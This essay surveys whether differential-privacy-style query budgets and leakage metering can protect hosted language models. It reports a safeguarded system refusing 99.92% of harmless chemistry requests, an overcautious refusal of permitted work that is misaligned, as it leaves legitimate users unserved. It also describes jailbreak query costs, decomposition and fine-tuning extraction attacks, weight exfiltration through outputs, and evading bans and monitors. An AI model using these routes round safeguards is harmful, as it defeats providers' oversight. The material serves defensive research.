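When a filter halts, the analyst can run no more queries on the same records. To keep the service running, an operator may let the budget refill, as Apple did when it began using differential privacy to collect customer data in 2016. Each computer added noise to its own data before sending it, so that even Apple would not see the true values. Apple didn't disclose how much privacy loss it allowed, but Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, found out by examining the code and configuration files and watching the system run.

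Each item of data had an ε of 1 or 2, which is within the usual range in research. But the system could send several items a day: two new words with an ε of 2 each, and one emoji, one search item and ten links into apps with an ε of 1 each. Under basic composition, these add up to 16 a day. The allowance renewed daily, with no lifetime limit that Tang and colleagues could find, so the total could reach 480 after thirty days and 5,840 after a year. Apple's only public comments on the budget included a promise to restrict the number of submissions "during a period", which is a rate limit.

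Renewing the budget daily is reasonable if each day's data is unrelated to the previous day's, but many facts about people don't change that fast. Suppose a device reports the same yes-or-no fact every day with an ε of 1, using a standard method that gives the true answer about 73% of the time and the opposite otherwise. One report leaves plenty of doubt, but after a year of reports, the more frequent answer is almost certainly the true one.

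Someone could exploit this only by knowing which reports came from the same device, and Apple said it attached no identifiers. That may well have protected users in practice, but differential privacy doesn't guarantee that protection. Tang and colleagues urged Apple to disclose its settings, give users a choice and set meaningful limits on daily and lifetime privacy loss. Their findings apply to one version of Apple's desktop system in 2017, and Apple may have changed its limits since.

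Other designers have abandoned the budget. *Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version of the system that Cohen and Nissim attacked. The system still allows unlimited queries, but it uses sticky noise, so the same query always gets the same error and repeating it gains nothing. Part of the noise depends on which people the query covers, which helps to stop an analyst from getting fresh noise by describing the same group in different words.

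Diffix Elm also has to deal with the problems that defeated the earlier methods. It hides small groups, but an analyst might uncover one by subtraction, as with a tracker. When the system detects that dropping one column from a query would put all the members of a hidden group into a single visible group, it merges the two. Hiding a group could also reveal something, so the system varies the minimum group size at random. It answers only counting queries written in a very restricted language, which makes it harder to ask for the many overlapping groups that reconstruction requires.

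Francis and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is weaker than differential privacy with a low ε, particularly against attackers with certain kinds of rare prior knowledge, but they say it gives analysts much more useful data. They support their privacy claims with many tests against known attacks. Earlier versions of Diffix gained new defenses as people discovered new attacks. Differential privacy limits privacy loss even from attacks nobody has thought of yet, but only while the operator enforces the budget.

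An operator must also decide whether all its analysts share one budget. A single budget protects the records even if the analysts pool their answers, but it leaves very little for each analyst. If 1,000 analysts share a total ε of 1 equally and the operator uses basic composition, each gets 0.001, enough for one count with an average error of 1,000. The analysts could instead publish their answers for everyone to use, since reading an old answer uses none of the budget, but that helps only those who want the same statistics.

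If each of 1,000 analysts has a separate budget of 1, one count can have an average error of just 1. But if they all pool their answers, the total limit rises to 1,000, which gives no protection. Separate budgets are therefore safe only if the operator can assume that each analyst is a different person and that analysts don't share their answers.

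## The case that leakage can be metered per query

Dinur and Nissim's attackers needed many answers because each one revealed only a little about the records. People who want to meter hosted models argue that the same holds for any secret. Learning a secret takes a certain number of bits, so capping the bits in each answer sets a minimum number of answers needed to learn it. For example, picking out one number from 64 takes six bits. If each answer carries at most a tenth of a bit, nobody can be sure of the number after fewer than 60 questions, however cleverly they choose them.

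This argument applies to a table of records, but it applies just as well to a password, a developer's hidden instructions or the missing step of a dangerous procedure, as long as the provider knows how many bits the attacker lacks and how many each answer can supply.

### A secret of known size

Both numbers are easiest to find when the secret is the model's own weights. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt suggested that the weights' size could make them easier to protect than most files. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives the example of a machine whose only outgoing wire carries at most 100 gigabytes a day. Even an intruder with full control of the machine would need at least ten days to steal a one-terabyte model. But the provider can't set the limit below what it has to send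 its customers, and an intruder can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit how much information an intruder can hide in a model's output. A trusted second machine runs the same query with the same random seed and checks whether the model would have produced each token. Computers differ slightly in their arithmetic, so the check has to tolerate some mismatches, and an intruder can hide information only within that tolerance. For a model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the usable leakage to less than 0.5%. By their estimate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The limit is proved for any intruder, given certain assumptions about the system. However, it applies to servers that someone has tampered with, and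 does not restrict what an ordinary customer can learn from the answers the model is supposed to give.

### The bits-per-query formula

Kaneko and Baldwin apply the argument to those answers. Their formula for the minimum number of queries is

N_min = log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

As before, T is what the attacker wants to find out, Z is what the provider shows in response to one query, and I(Z;T) is their mutual information in bits. The attacker accepts a probability ε of failing. This ε is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.

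An attacker who accepts a 1% chance of failure needs 6.64 bits (log₂ 100). If each response leaks 0.01 bits, the minimum is 664 queries, which would take seven days at 100 queries a day. If each response leaks 0.5 bits, the minimum is 14 queries. Cutting the chance of failure tenfold, to 0.1%, raises the requirement by only half, to 9.97 bits, or 997 queries at the lower leakage rate.

The proof has two steps. First, N responses can't reveal more than N times the most that any one of them can reveal. This limit has to hold whatever the attacker has already learned. In the number game, "Is it 42?" yields very little at the start but a full bit when only two candidates are left. Second, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives the number of bits needed to identify one of K equally likely possibilities with a given chance of failure. Together they give

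N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I(Z;T)

For a 1% chance of failure, this minimum is at least as high as the simple formula's whenever K is 211 or more. It is much higher for long secrets. A random string of 20 letters has about 94 bits of entropy, so at 0.5 bits per query an attacker needs at least 185 queries, while the simple formula gives a minimum of 14.

For a yes-or-no target, such as whether an attack succeeds, the simple formula can overstate the minimum number of queries an attacker needs. A response that settles the matter carries one bit, so one query is enough, but the formula gives seven. The same can happen when each response is only weak evidence. Suppose each response independently points to the right answer 55% of the time, which leaks about 0.0072 bits. The formula gives about 920 queries, but an attacker who takes the majority answer from about 540 responses is right 99% of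 the time. The formula gives the right order of magnitude, but a provider who relied on it to allow 900 queries would have allowed too many.

### What the experiments found

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the formula on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. Two of their automated attack methods revised each attempt based on earlier responses, while another only reworded its requests. Every attack stopped after 2,000 queries if it hadn't succeeded.

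To estimate leakage, the researchers trained a small language model to distinguish real pairs of a response and its outcome from randomly shuffled pairs. The better the model does this, the more a response must reveal about the outcome. They converted its performance into bits in three standard ways and kept the highest figure.

For the attacks that adapted, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage, so twice the leakage meant half the queries. On logarithmic axes, exact inverse proportion gives a slope of −1, and the average slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. For the attacks that only reworded their requests, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, because they made little use of what the responses revealed. Exposing reasoning or token probabilities added about half a bit of leakage per query. Kaneko and Baldwin report that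 this cut the median jailbreak budget from thousands of queries to tens, although the cap on attempts means the higher figure can't exceed two thousand.

This close fit is weaker support for the theory than it looks. The theorem concerns a secret that is fixed before the first query. The success of a jailbreak depends on the prompt, and the experiments judged it from the model's reply. When successes are rare, a typical reply carries little information about success and the attack also takes many queries, so some inverse relationship would appear even if the theorem didn't apply.

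Leakage can be much higher than in these examples. *Spore* (2026), which applies the same formula to the extraction of private data, reports more than one bit per query for GPT-5.4. At 1.5 bits per query, extracting the formula's 6.64 bits would take five queries.

### Counting only dangerous information

A provider doesn't want to ration everything a customer learns. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, count only information that makes someone more confident of the answer to a forbidden question. If the probability that an attacker assigns to the harmful answer moves from p to p′, the impermissible information leakage is

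p′ log₂(p′/p)

A rise in the attacker's confidence in a harmful answer from 10% to 90% counts as 2.85 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but it counts as only 0.03 bits because the attacker still considers the answer very unlikely. Becoming certain of a harmless answer adds nothing to the total, although mutual information would count it as leakage.

A provider offers a (k, ε) guarantee if the average leakage from k queries is at most ε, for any choice of queries and any attacker in a specified class. The class depends on what attackers believe before querying, so the provider has to decide how much prior knowledge to allow for.

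It is easier to limit one answer than every possible combination of answers. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most

kε + D

The first term is a simple sum, as in the basic composition rule for differential privacy. D measures how strongly each answer depends on the earlier ones, given what the attacker wants to know. Differential privacy needs no such term because its limit on each answer holds regardless of what the attacker has already seen.

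D can account for all of the leakage. Suppose the secret is a four-digit code. One answer gives a random four-digit number, and another gives the code minus that number, with 10,000 added if the result is negative. Either answer alone reveals nothing about the code, so ε is zero. Adding the two numbers, and subtracting 10,000 if the sum is 10,000 or more, reveals the code, so all 13.3 bits come from D.

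D disappears if the answers are independent of one another once the attacker's target is fixed, or if the target fully determines them. A provider can't count on either condition, particularly against decomposition attacks like the one Glukhov and colleagues carried out, which look for answers that reveal more together than apart. Their theorem also assumes that the attacker chooses all the queries in advance, while real attackers can read one answer before asking the next question.

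### Answering at random

Glukhov and colleagues give an example of a mechanism that meets the guarantee. With probability t, the service returns the model's answer, and otherwise it returns an empty reply. To keep the average leakage per query down to ε, the provider sets

t = ε / (leakage from the worst single answer)

or answers every time if this exceeds 1.

Suppose the worst answer leaks 2 units and the provider will allow 100 queries to leak 0.5 units in total. If the answers don't depend on one another, each query may leak 0.005 units on average. The share of queries the model may answer, t, is then 0.005 divided by 2, or one in 400. Someone who sends 100 queries has about a 22% chance of getting any answer. The guarantee covers only the average, so most attackers would learn nothing, but a lucky one could get the worst answer in full.

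Wherever the provider applies this mechanism, the expected usefulness of a query falls to a fraction t of its normal value, here 0.25%, even if the user is honest. The provider could exempt harmless queries only if it could recognise them.

Glukhov and colleagues also derive a limit that applies to any mechanism with the same guarantee for single answers. An honest user can learn at most

ε + H(U|A) + R

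from one answer. U is what the user wants to know, and A is the answer to a forbidden question. H(U|A) is the uncertainty about U that would remain for someone whose beliefs about A matched the attacker's, and R is how far the reply would steer an attacker towards harmless conclusions. The limit uses whichever forbidden question and attacker give the lowest total. For someone who wants a bread recipe, H(U|A) is large and the limit hardly matters. For a vaccine researcher who needs the same fact as an attacker and starts with the same beliefs, H(U|A) adds nothing. Unless R is large, that researcher can learn little more than ε.

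### Secrets that come out all at once

Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, and an attempt to draw out such a passage word for word either succeeds or fails. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, measure protection by the number of attempts an attacker should expect to need. A service is (l, b)-inextractable if drawing out any protected passage of at least l tokens takes at least 2^b attempts on average. If the best possible attempt at the most exposed passage succeeds with probability p, then

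b = −log₂ p

When b is 10, the best attempt works one time in 1,024. An attacker who makes 1,024 attempts has a 63% chance of success, and needs about 4,700 attempts for a 99% chance.

In the number game, by contrast, ten yes-or-no answers can identify one number among 1,024, because each answer halves the candidates. An attacker trying to extract a passage learns almost nothing from a failed attempt. A cap of 100 queries would limit this attacker's chance of success to 9%, but it wouldn't hinder someone who can narrow down the possibilities. A query budget therefore works best when partial answers are useless.

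To estimate b, Liu and colleagues run the model on the true passage and record how highly it ranks each correct token. If the correct token ranks fourth, an attacker can get it with a probability of at most one in four, even with full control of the settings for randomness. The limits for successive tokens multiply, so ranks of 1, 2, 1 and 4 give one in eight, and b is 3. If an attacker would accept any of M passages, b can fall by up to log₂ M. With b at 32 and a million protected passages, the guarantee falls from about 4.3 billion expected attempts to about 4,300.

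Differential privacy limits how much training on a passage can raise the chance that the model produces it, but it doesn't guarantee that the chance is low, because a model may be likely to produce a famous passage anyway. Other measures helped more in Liu and colleagues' tests. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a collection of book text, an attacker could extract 20% of the passages in up to 2³² expected attempts. Additional training cut this to 0.4%, and adding limits on access to token probabilities cut it to 0.03%.

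These results concern exact wording, but a paraphrase of a dangerous procedure may be just as useful as the original. Liu and colleagues extend their analysis to similar texts only by assuming that the model assigns those texts similar probabilities.

### A limit for every attacker

The main objection to metering is that these bounds protect a secret only if the limit on leakage holds for every attacker, while experiments estimate leakage only for particular ones. Even Liu and colleagues' estimate, which allows for the best sampling settings, relies on tests to judge which prompt is best. They found that the original preceding text worked about as well as prompts that took hundreds of times more queries to develop, but an untested prompt could still work better.

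A more basic problem with Kaneko and Baldwin's estimates is that all three of their methods give lower bounds on leakage, and a provider needs an upper bound to set a safe cap. Taking the highest of the three estimates doesn't provide one. If a provider estimates 0.01 bits per query and sets a cap of 663 queries, but a better attacker gets 0.5 bits per query, the cap allows nearly 50 times the formula's minimum number of queries for that attacker.

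Collecting more data may not help much when the secret is large. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee a lower bound much above 2 ln N + 5 from N samples. The bound is in nats, each about 1.44 bits, so guaranteeing even 100 bits of leakage would take about 90 trillion samples. They also found an error in a proof that one of the methods Kaneko and Baldwin used converges quickly. Methods without a guarantee may still work well in practice, and the limit hardly matters for a yes-or-no target, which can leak at most one bit.

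In recent tests, measured leakage depended heavily on the choice of attacker. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 private facts about users and had it do routine tasks. A general-purpose AI judge, looking for signs of those facts in the model's output, flagged 8% of the facts that were true of a user and 2% of those that weren't. A decoder trained on that model's outputs flagged 64% of the true facts and 32% of the false ones, widening the gap from 6 percentage points to 32. A provider that relied on the judge would have concluded that very little was leaking.

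Because mutual information is an average, it can also hide the risk of losing the whole secret at once. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, discuss an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith. For an 80-bit secret, the example compares a system that reveals the whole secret one time in eight with one that always reveals the first 11 bits. The first leaks about 10.2 bits on average and the second leaks 11, so the first looks slightly safer by this measure. Yet an attacker has at least a one-in-eight chance of getting the whole secret from the first system, and a one-in-2⁶⁹ chance from the second.

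Issa and colleagues propose a stricter measure called maximal leakage. If a system leaks ℓ bits by this measure, seeing its output multiplies the chance of guessing anything about the secret by at most 2^ℓ, so the provider doesn't have to know what the attacker wants to guess. If each answer leaks at most 0.1 bits, whatever came before it, 100 answers leak at most 10 bits, which raises a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly to at most about one in a thousand. A query budget needs this kind of limit, but measuring maximal leakage from samples takes more data as the number of possible outputs grows, and the number of possible text answers is enormous.

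A provider can avoid measuring leakage by restricting the answers, since a yes or no reveals at most one bit. The limit for ordinary text is much higher. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 17 bits per token, so a 600-token answer could carry about 10,000 bits. A budget based on that limit would allow almost no queries.

Even one-bit answers can help someone who already knows most of what they need. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues had a small model, Claude Haiku, attempt a problem, put ten yes-or-no questions to the stronger Claude Opus, and revise its answer. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had failed, Haiku then solved between 23% and 72% on the easier sets and between 7% and 38% on the harder ones. Much of the gain came from trying again. On school mathematics problems, Haiku solved 23% with Opus's help and 19% when it answered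 its own questions, and on one set of competition problems it did slightly better alone. The clearest gain from Opus's answers was in geometry, where they raised the share solved from 28% to 37%. Ten bits are far too few to convey a geometry solution, but they can be enough to correct one that is nearly right. A provider that limits every answer to one bit therefore still has to know how many bits each user lacks.

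## The case that a model is not like a database

A provider that meters leakage needs to know what it is protecting and how much of it each user already has. Critics can object that neither is well defined for the dangerous knowledge in a model, whereas the operator of a patient database can at least count the records. They can also object that other assumptions behind the database theorems fail. Their arguments come mostly from privacy research and from work on machine unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model.

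### No list of records

Differential privacy compares a database with a neighbour that differs in one person's record. The equivalent for a model would be an otherwise identical model that lacks one piece of hazardous knowledge. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, explain why such a model is hard to define. A fact may be fairly localised, but an ability depends on a combination of many pieces of knowledge, each of which may be harmless. After unlearning how to make a certain chemical, a model may still be able to derive the method from the chemistry it retains. They think unlearning suits privacy best, because the target there is a specific set of data points. For dangerous abilities, they expect that developers will keep redefining the target as they discover new ways the abilities can appear. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*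 (2024) also questions whether anyone can clearly define the boundaries of a topic such as synthetic biology.

A developer could treat each training document as a record and train a second model without one of those documents. But if a hundred other documents explain the same step, both models will be able to explain it. Differential privacy would then protect the document but leave the knowledge available.

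Domingo-Ferrer notes that machine learning has no formal theory of reconstruction like Dinur and Nissim's, although researchers have proved some bounds on the risk. Someone who reconstructs training data also has no objective test of whether the result is right, which gives models some protection that databases lack. Dinur and Nissim's attacker can check a candidate database against the answers, but someone who has pieced together a procedure from a model's answers may have to try it to find out whether it works.

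Supporters of metering can reply that the provider should pick a definite target, as Kaneko and Baldwin do. Fairoze and colleagues study private facts in a model's input, where the database view fits well. Their attacker tries to answer a yes-or-no question about a fixed secret and must know the secret's length beforehand. For hazardous knowledge, Glukhov and colleagues have the provider specify forbidden questions and the forbidden answers to each. This gives the meter something to count, but it protects only what is on the list. One of their examples of a forbidden set is every text that contains working malware, which nobody could list in full.

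### Long answers

A database query that counts patients among a million returns at most 20 bits. A page of model output, at 860 tokens and a limit of about 17 bits per token, could carry nearly 15,000. Few of those bits are likely to concern a hazard, and it can be hard to tell which ones do. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories, but other models could often identify it from the text. Short jokes revealed almost nothing about the word. Models with 12 billion or more parameters leaked the word, but those with 3 or 8 billion didn't.

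The length of a model's response doesn't matter if the provider counts only bits about the target. The correct answer to a multiple-choice question with four equally likely options holds two bits, so a page of output can't leak more than two bits about it. But one page can easily hold both bits, so a cap on the number of pages gives no protection.

How the provider adds up leakage across many secrets also matters. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes a database that publishes the record of one patient chosen at random. With 1,000 patients and one bit each, an answer gives away an average of a thousandth of a bit about each patient. A limit on mutual information for each patient could therefore allow this, although every answer completely exposes one of them. Similarly, a provider that protected 1,000 dangerous facts and limited the average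 leakage about each could give away a whole fact in every answer. A limit on the total leakage for all 1,000 facts would prevent this, but the provider would need a complete list of them.

### What the asker already knows

Suppose a dangerous procedure has ten steps, with four equally plausible options for each, and each answer from the model reveals the right option for one step. For an expert who already knows the other nine steps, one answer raises the chance of getting the whole procedure right from one in four to certainty, which is a leak of two bits by Glukhov and colleagues' measure. For a novice who knows none of the steps, one answer raises that chance from about one in a million to one in 262,000, a leak of less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit. If the novice keeps asking, the total reaches 4.5 bits after nine steps and 20 after the tenth. The last answer therefore accounts for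 most of the leakage, although it contains no more information than the others.

Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows. Kasiviswanathan and Smith compare what an attacker concludes from the real database with what they would conclude if one person's record were replaced by a default value. When ε is 0.1, the probability the attacker assigns to any statement differs by at most about 10.5 percentage points between the two cases.

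However, differential privacy doesn't limit how much the attacker learns overall. In Kasiviswanathan and Smith's example, an insurer learns from a study that smoking is linked to lung disease and raises the premium of Alice, a smoker. The insurer would do so whether or not Alice took part in the study, so differential privacy allows it. A dangerous step in a procedure is also a general fact about the world, like the link between smoking and disease, and differential privacy is designed to let people learn such facts.

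A provider would need to limit how much the answers change what a user knows. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, prove that no useful database can do this against every attacker. In their example, a person's exact height is private and a database gives average heights by nationality. An attacker who has heard that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up the average and work out her height. The hint reveals little without the database, and the attack works even if her record isn't in it. Dwork and Naor call the attacker in their general proof "arguably contrived", but an expert who lacks one step is a realistic example of the same problem.

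One way around the proof is to assume something about the attacker. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) describes a common assumption, that the attacker knows every record except the target's. Glukhov and colleagues also assume a particular class of attackers. Protection based on such assumptions can fail if attackers know more than assumed. In an example from *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025), publishing an exact average is safe against attackers with one assumed set of beliefs, but unsafe if they may also know something about the data.

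A cautious provider would treat every user as an expert who is missing one step. It would then have to withhold nearly every relevant answer, even from honest researchers.

That may be far stricter than necessary for most users. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt tasks that model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 who could use AI models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, and participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, well within an allowance of 100. So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a real benefit from AI, and the group with AI got further through most of the steps.

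Novices did much better on computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that allowed a comparison, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that many novices failed to get or recognise the best answers. Both studies used models from 2025, and current models are considerably stronger. The results still suggest that the usefulness of the same answers can vary greatly with the user and the task.

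### When the useful part is the dangerous part

Noise can protect a hospital's patients without ruining research, because researchers want the totals and patients want to keep their individual records private.

Dangerous knowledge often can't be separated from useful knowledge. An engineer trying to fix a flaw in a power company's software and an intruder trying to exploit it both need to know where it is. Barez and colleagues add that removing such knowledge may stop a model from recognising and avoiding similar flaws in its own work. A meter that limits how much the intruder can learn about the flaw also limits how much the engineer can learn.

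Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They asked a demonstration system with filters against chemical weapons questions how to make ordinary organic compounds, and it refused 99.92% of the requests. It even refused to name the easiest and safest chemical to make.

The overlap is partial, since a bread recipe is irrelevant to a power company's software. The provider could restrict a narrow set of subjects and exempt professionals whose identity it has checked. The budget would then depend on both who is asking and what the answers reveal.

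### Abilities that no single answer contains

Kaunismaa and colleagues also tested whether harmless answers could improve a model's performance on dangerous tasks. They collected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 5,000 questions about making harmless chemicals, after filtering out compounds relevant to weapons. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model already modified not to refuse requests, on those answers. On eight chemical weapons tasks, the training closed about 39% of the gap between Llama and a jailbroken Claude.

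Training on Llama's own answers or on chemistry textbooks gave little or no improvement, although the textbooks covered only school and undergraduate material. In a separate comparison, answers about making organic compounds closed 34% of the gap, while answers about inorganic chemistry closed 11%, so Llama was learning more than Claude's style. The scores came from an AI judge that agreed with human experts' preferences 88% of the time, so they measure how good the written instructions appear rather than whether they work in a laboratory.

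The training answers contained no dangerous procedures. Llama already had much of the underlying knowledge, and the harmless answers helped it apply that knowledge to dangerous tasks. A meter that checked each answer for forbidden information could have recorded almost no leakage.

The basic counting argument still holds, because a student model can't get more information from the answers than the answers contain. But the limit this sets is too high to be useful. The answers came to 9.7 million tokens, which could carry about 165 million bits, and nobody knows how many bits the student was missing. A provider could instead count all answers in closely related subjects, but that would also use up the budgets of ordinary chemists.

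### Noise in words

An error of ten in a count affects everyone who uses the count in much the same way, but the effects of an error in instructions are harder to predict. Kaunismaa and colleagues point out that a reaction temperature a few degrees off may only make a synthesis slightly less effective, while the wrong solvent may destroy the product. A provider that added random mistakes could therefore leave a dangerous procedure usable and ruin an honest chemist's experiment. Honest users might also miss the mistakes, since the researchers' best automated grader caught only about half of the realistic ones they planted in procedures. An error in code may stop the program from running, but a skilled attacker may fix it.

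The randomness already present in a model's answers doesn't reduce leakage the way noise does in a database. Kaneko and Baldwin found that lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, reduced leakage and made attacks take more queries. Database noise is independent of the records, but a model's varied answers all draw on information stored in the model, so repeated sampling can reveal information that the most likely answer omits.

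Glukhov and colleagues' random empty replies come closer to database noise, because the decision to withhold an answer doesn't depend on its content.

### What carries over

The counting argument carries over for any defined target, because it doesn't require separate records or added noise.

Composition is a problem for models as well as databases. Glukhov and colleagues compare filters that judge each answer separately with early attempts to anonymise data by removing names. Those attempts failed because people could combine the remaining details with outside information. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) explains why differential privacy withstands such combinations, but a model's answers don't have the same guarantee. A provider also can't rely on total leakage growing only with the square root of the number of queries, because that slower growth depends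 on random errors partly cancelling out, and the correct steps of a procedure don't cancel.

| Assumption for databases | Does it hold for hosted models? | Possible patch |
|---|---|---|
| A large secret takes many answers if each reveals little | Yes, for a defined target | None needed, but the provider must find a reliable limit per answer |
| Answers that are safe separately may be unsafe together | Yes | Add up leakage and allow for dependence between answers |
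| The secret is a fixed list of records | For passwords and hidden instructions, but not for hazardous knowledge in general | List forbidden questions and answers |
| Each answer is small | Not for free text | Restrict answers to a few options |
| The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows | Not for measures of hazardous leakage | Assume an expert attacker and withhold more from everyone |
| Useful results don't depend on any one secret | Often not, because of dual use | Exempt checked professionals |
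| The attacker needs answers about the secret itself | No, a student model can learn from harmless answers | Count answers in related subjects |
| Noise protects the secret and keeps answers useful | Rarely for instructions or code | Withhold answers at random, at a high cost to users |

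## The case for limits as a source of cost and delay

A provider that can't measure how much an answer leaks can still make extraction slow and expensive by capping queries. People who work in security tend to value limits for this reason. They want a cap to delay attackers long enough for the provider to notice them, close their accounts or fix the weakness they are using, but they don't expect it to make misuse or copying impossible.

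Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* applies this reasoning to biological weapons. The post proposes defenses meant to work even if people keep finding jailbreaks. Its key assumption is that a small group without top experts would need many hours of advice from a model, and so at least hundreds of queries. The provider would put biology questions on a separate, more expensive service and check each customer's passport. Several AI monitors would score every exchange, and people would review the most suspicious ones. The provider would permanently ban anyone it caught seeking a weapon and report them to the FBI.

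The monitors don't have to be very good, because one detection ends the attempt. Suppose they catch each dangerous query with a probability of 5%, and an attacker needs 100 queries. The chance of catching the attacker is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The figure falls to 79% for 30 queries, 26% for six and 5% for one. Redwood Research concedes that one to 30 queries might be enough if models sometimes give exceptionally good answers. It thinks such answers probably wouldn't help much, but says the disagreement may depend on this point.

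The calculation also assumes that each query gives the provider an independent chance of detecting the attacker. If one attacker in ten has a trick that always fools the monitors, the provider can't catch more than 90% of attackers, however many queries they send. Redwood Research hopes to prevent this by using varied monitors, which an attacker can't test many times without getting banned. Even if the provider has a 99.4% chance of catching each attacker, there is a 70% chance that at least one out of 200 succeeds. The post therefore suggests shutting down the service or tightening its controls if more than three FBI investigations are open at once.

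The post allows far more misuse for cybercrime. It suggests that keeping damage below $100 million might only require keeping criminal queries below about 100,000, which implies an average of $1,000 in damage per query. This assumes that AI mainly makes existing hackers' work cheaper. The post treats Claude 2 and GPT-4 as current models, and the assumption is much weaker now. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model might be able to develop working attacks on well-defended systems. Such a model could do serious damage in far fewer queries.

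### Official advice

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, advises operators to limit the number and rate of requests. The July 2026 revision recommends combining short-term rate limits with longer-term quotas and applying them to each user, organisation or device. According to the entry, limits can increase the time and cost of an attack. It also advises operators to watch for people who rotate accounts or use stolen credentials, and warns that limits may not stop attacks that need few requests. It doesn't suggest a safe number of queries.

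Other security bodies give similar advice. A draft certification requirement from HITRUST, which sets information security standards, covers the total number and rate of a user's requests. *Input threats*, from the software security foundation OWASP, includes rate limits among its general controls against malicious inputs. It makes an exception for attackers who can use the same or a similar model elsewhere, since they can develop an attack there without using their allowance.

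RAND's guide to model extraction includes query limits among the safeguards that make extraction harder. RAND rates the consequences of extraction as high, partly because attackers can practise on the copy before they attack the original. Its list of basic precautions, *Baseline Security Controls*, puts less emphasis on query limits. For models in use, it recommends monitoring for misuse and paying people who report jailbreaks, but doesn't mention a query limit.

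### The cost of replacing accounts

A simple model shows when bans make extraction expensive. Suppose an attacker needs Q queries, loses an account after m queries on average, and pays c for each account. The attacker needs about Q/m accounts, which cost

cQ/m

In a hypothetical case where copying an ability takes 100,000 queries, an account lasts 500 queries on average and each account costs $5, the attacker needs about 200 accounts and pays about $1,000. If getting a hazardous answer takes only six queries, the attacker pays $5 for one account and has about a 1% chance of losing it before finishing.

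Bans in this example add one cent to the price of each query. Catching attackers ten times sooner would raise the total for 100,000 queries to $10,000. While accounts are cheap, faster detection could raise it to at most $500,000, the total if the provider closed every account after a single query. Making accounts harder to get has no such ceiling, and it is the only one of the two measures that affects someone who needs six queries.

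An attacker can avoid most of the delay from a per-account rate limit by running accounts in parallel. At 100 queries a day per account, an attacker who uses 200 accounts one at a time needs 1,000 days to send 100,000 queries. An attacker who runs all 200 at once needs five days and pays the same $1,000.

An average of 500 queries per account is fairly close to what providers have seen. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, cite Anthropic's report of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account.

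### Charging in computing time

A provider can make suspicious users do extra work instead of banning them. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) presents a system for image classifiers in which users must solve a puzzle before they see an answer. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had proposed such puzzles in 1993 to make junk mail take more computation to send.

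The server sends the user's computer a string of characters, and the computer has to find an ending for it. The ending is right if a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled string of bits, gives an output that starts with k zeros for the completed string. The only practical method is trial and error, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution by running the hash function once.

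Dziedzic and colleagues set the puzzle's difficulty with a method adapted from differential privacy. The provider trains between 50 and 250 models on different parts of its data and has them all answer the query. If they disagree, the answer depends more on particular training examples, so it counts as leaking more information. The provider keeps a running total for each user and compares it with the total expected from an ordinary user after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

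In one test, an ordinary user sent 10,000 queries to a model that recognises handwritten digits, and the puzzles raised the total time from 74 to 84 seconds. For an attacker who sent unrelated photographs, the time rose from 74 seconds to almost six hours. That delay isn't much of a deterrent, since the attacker still got a copy with 98.7% accuracy. The most effective attacker used unlabelled pictures of digits, which looked like ordinary traffic. That attack used 8,000 queries, took 67 seconds instead of 59, and produced a copy with 99.5% accuracy.

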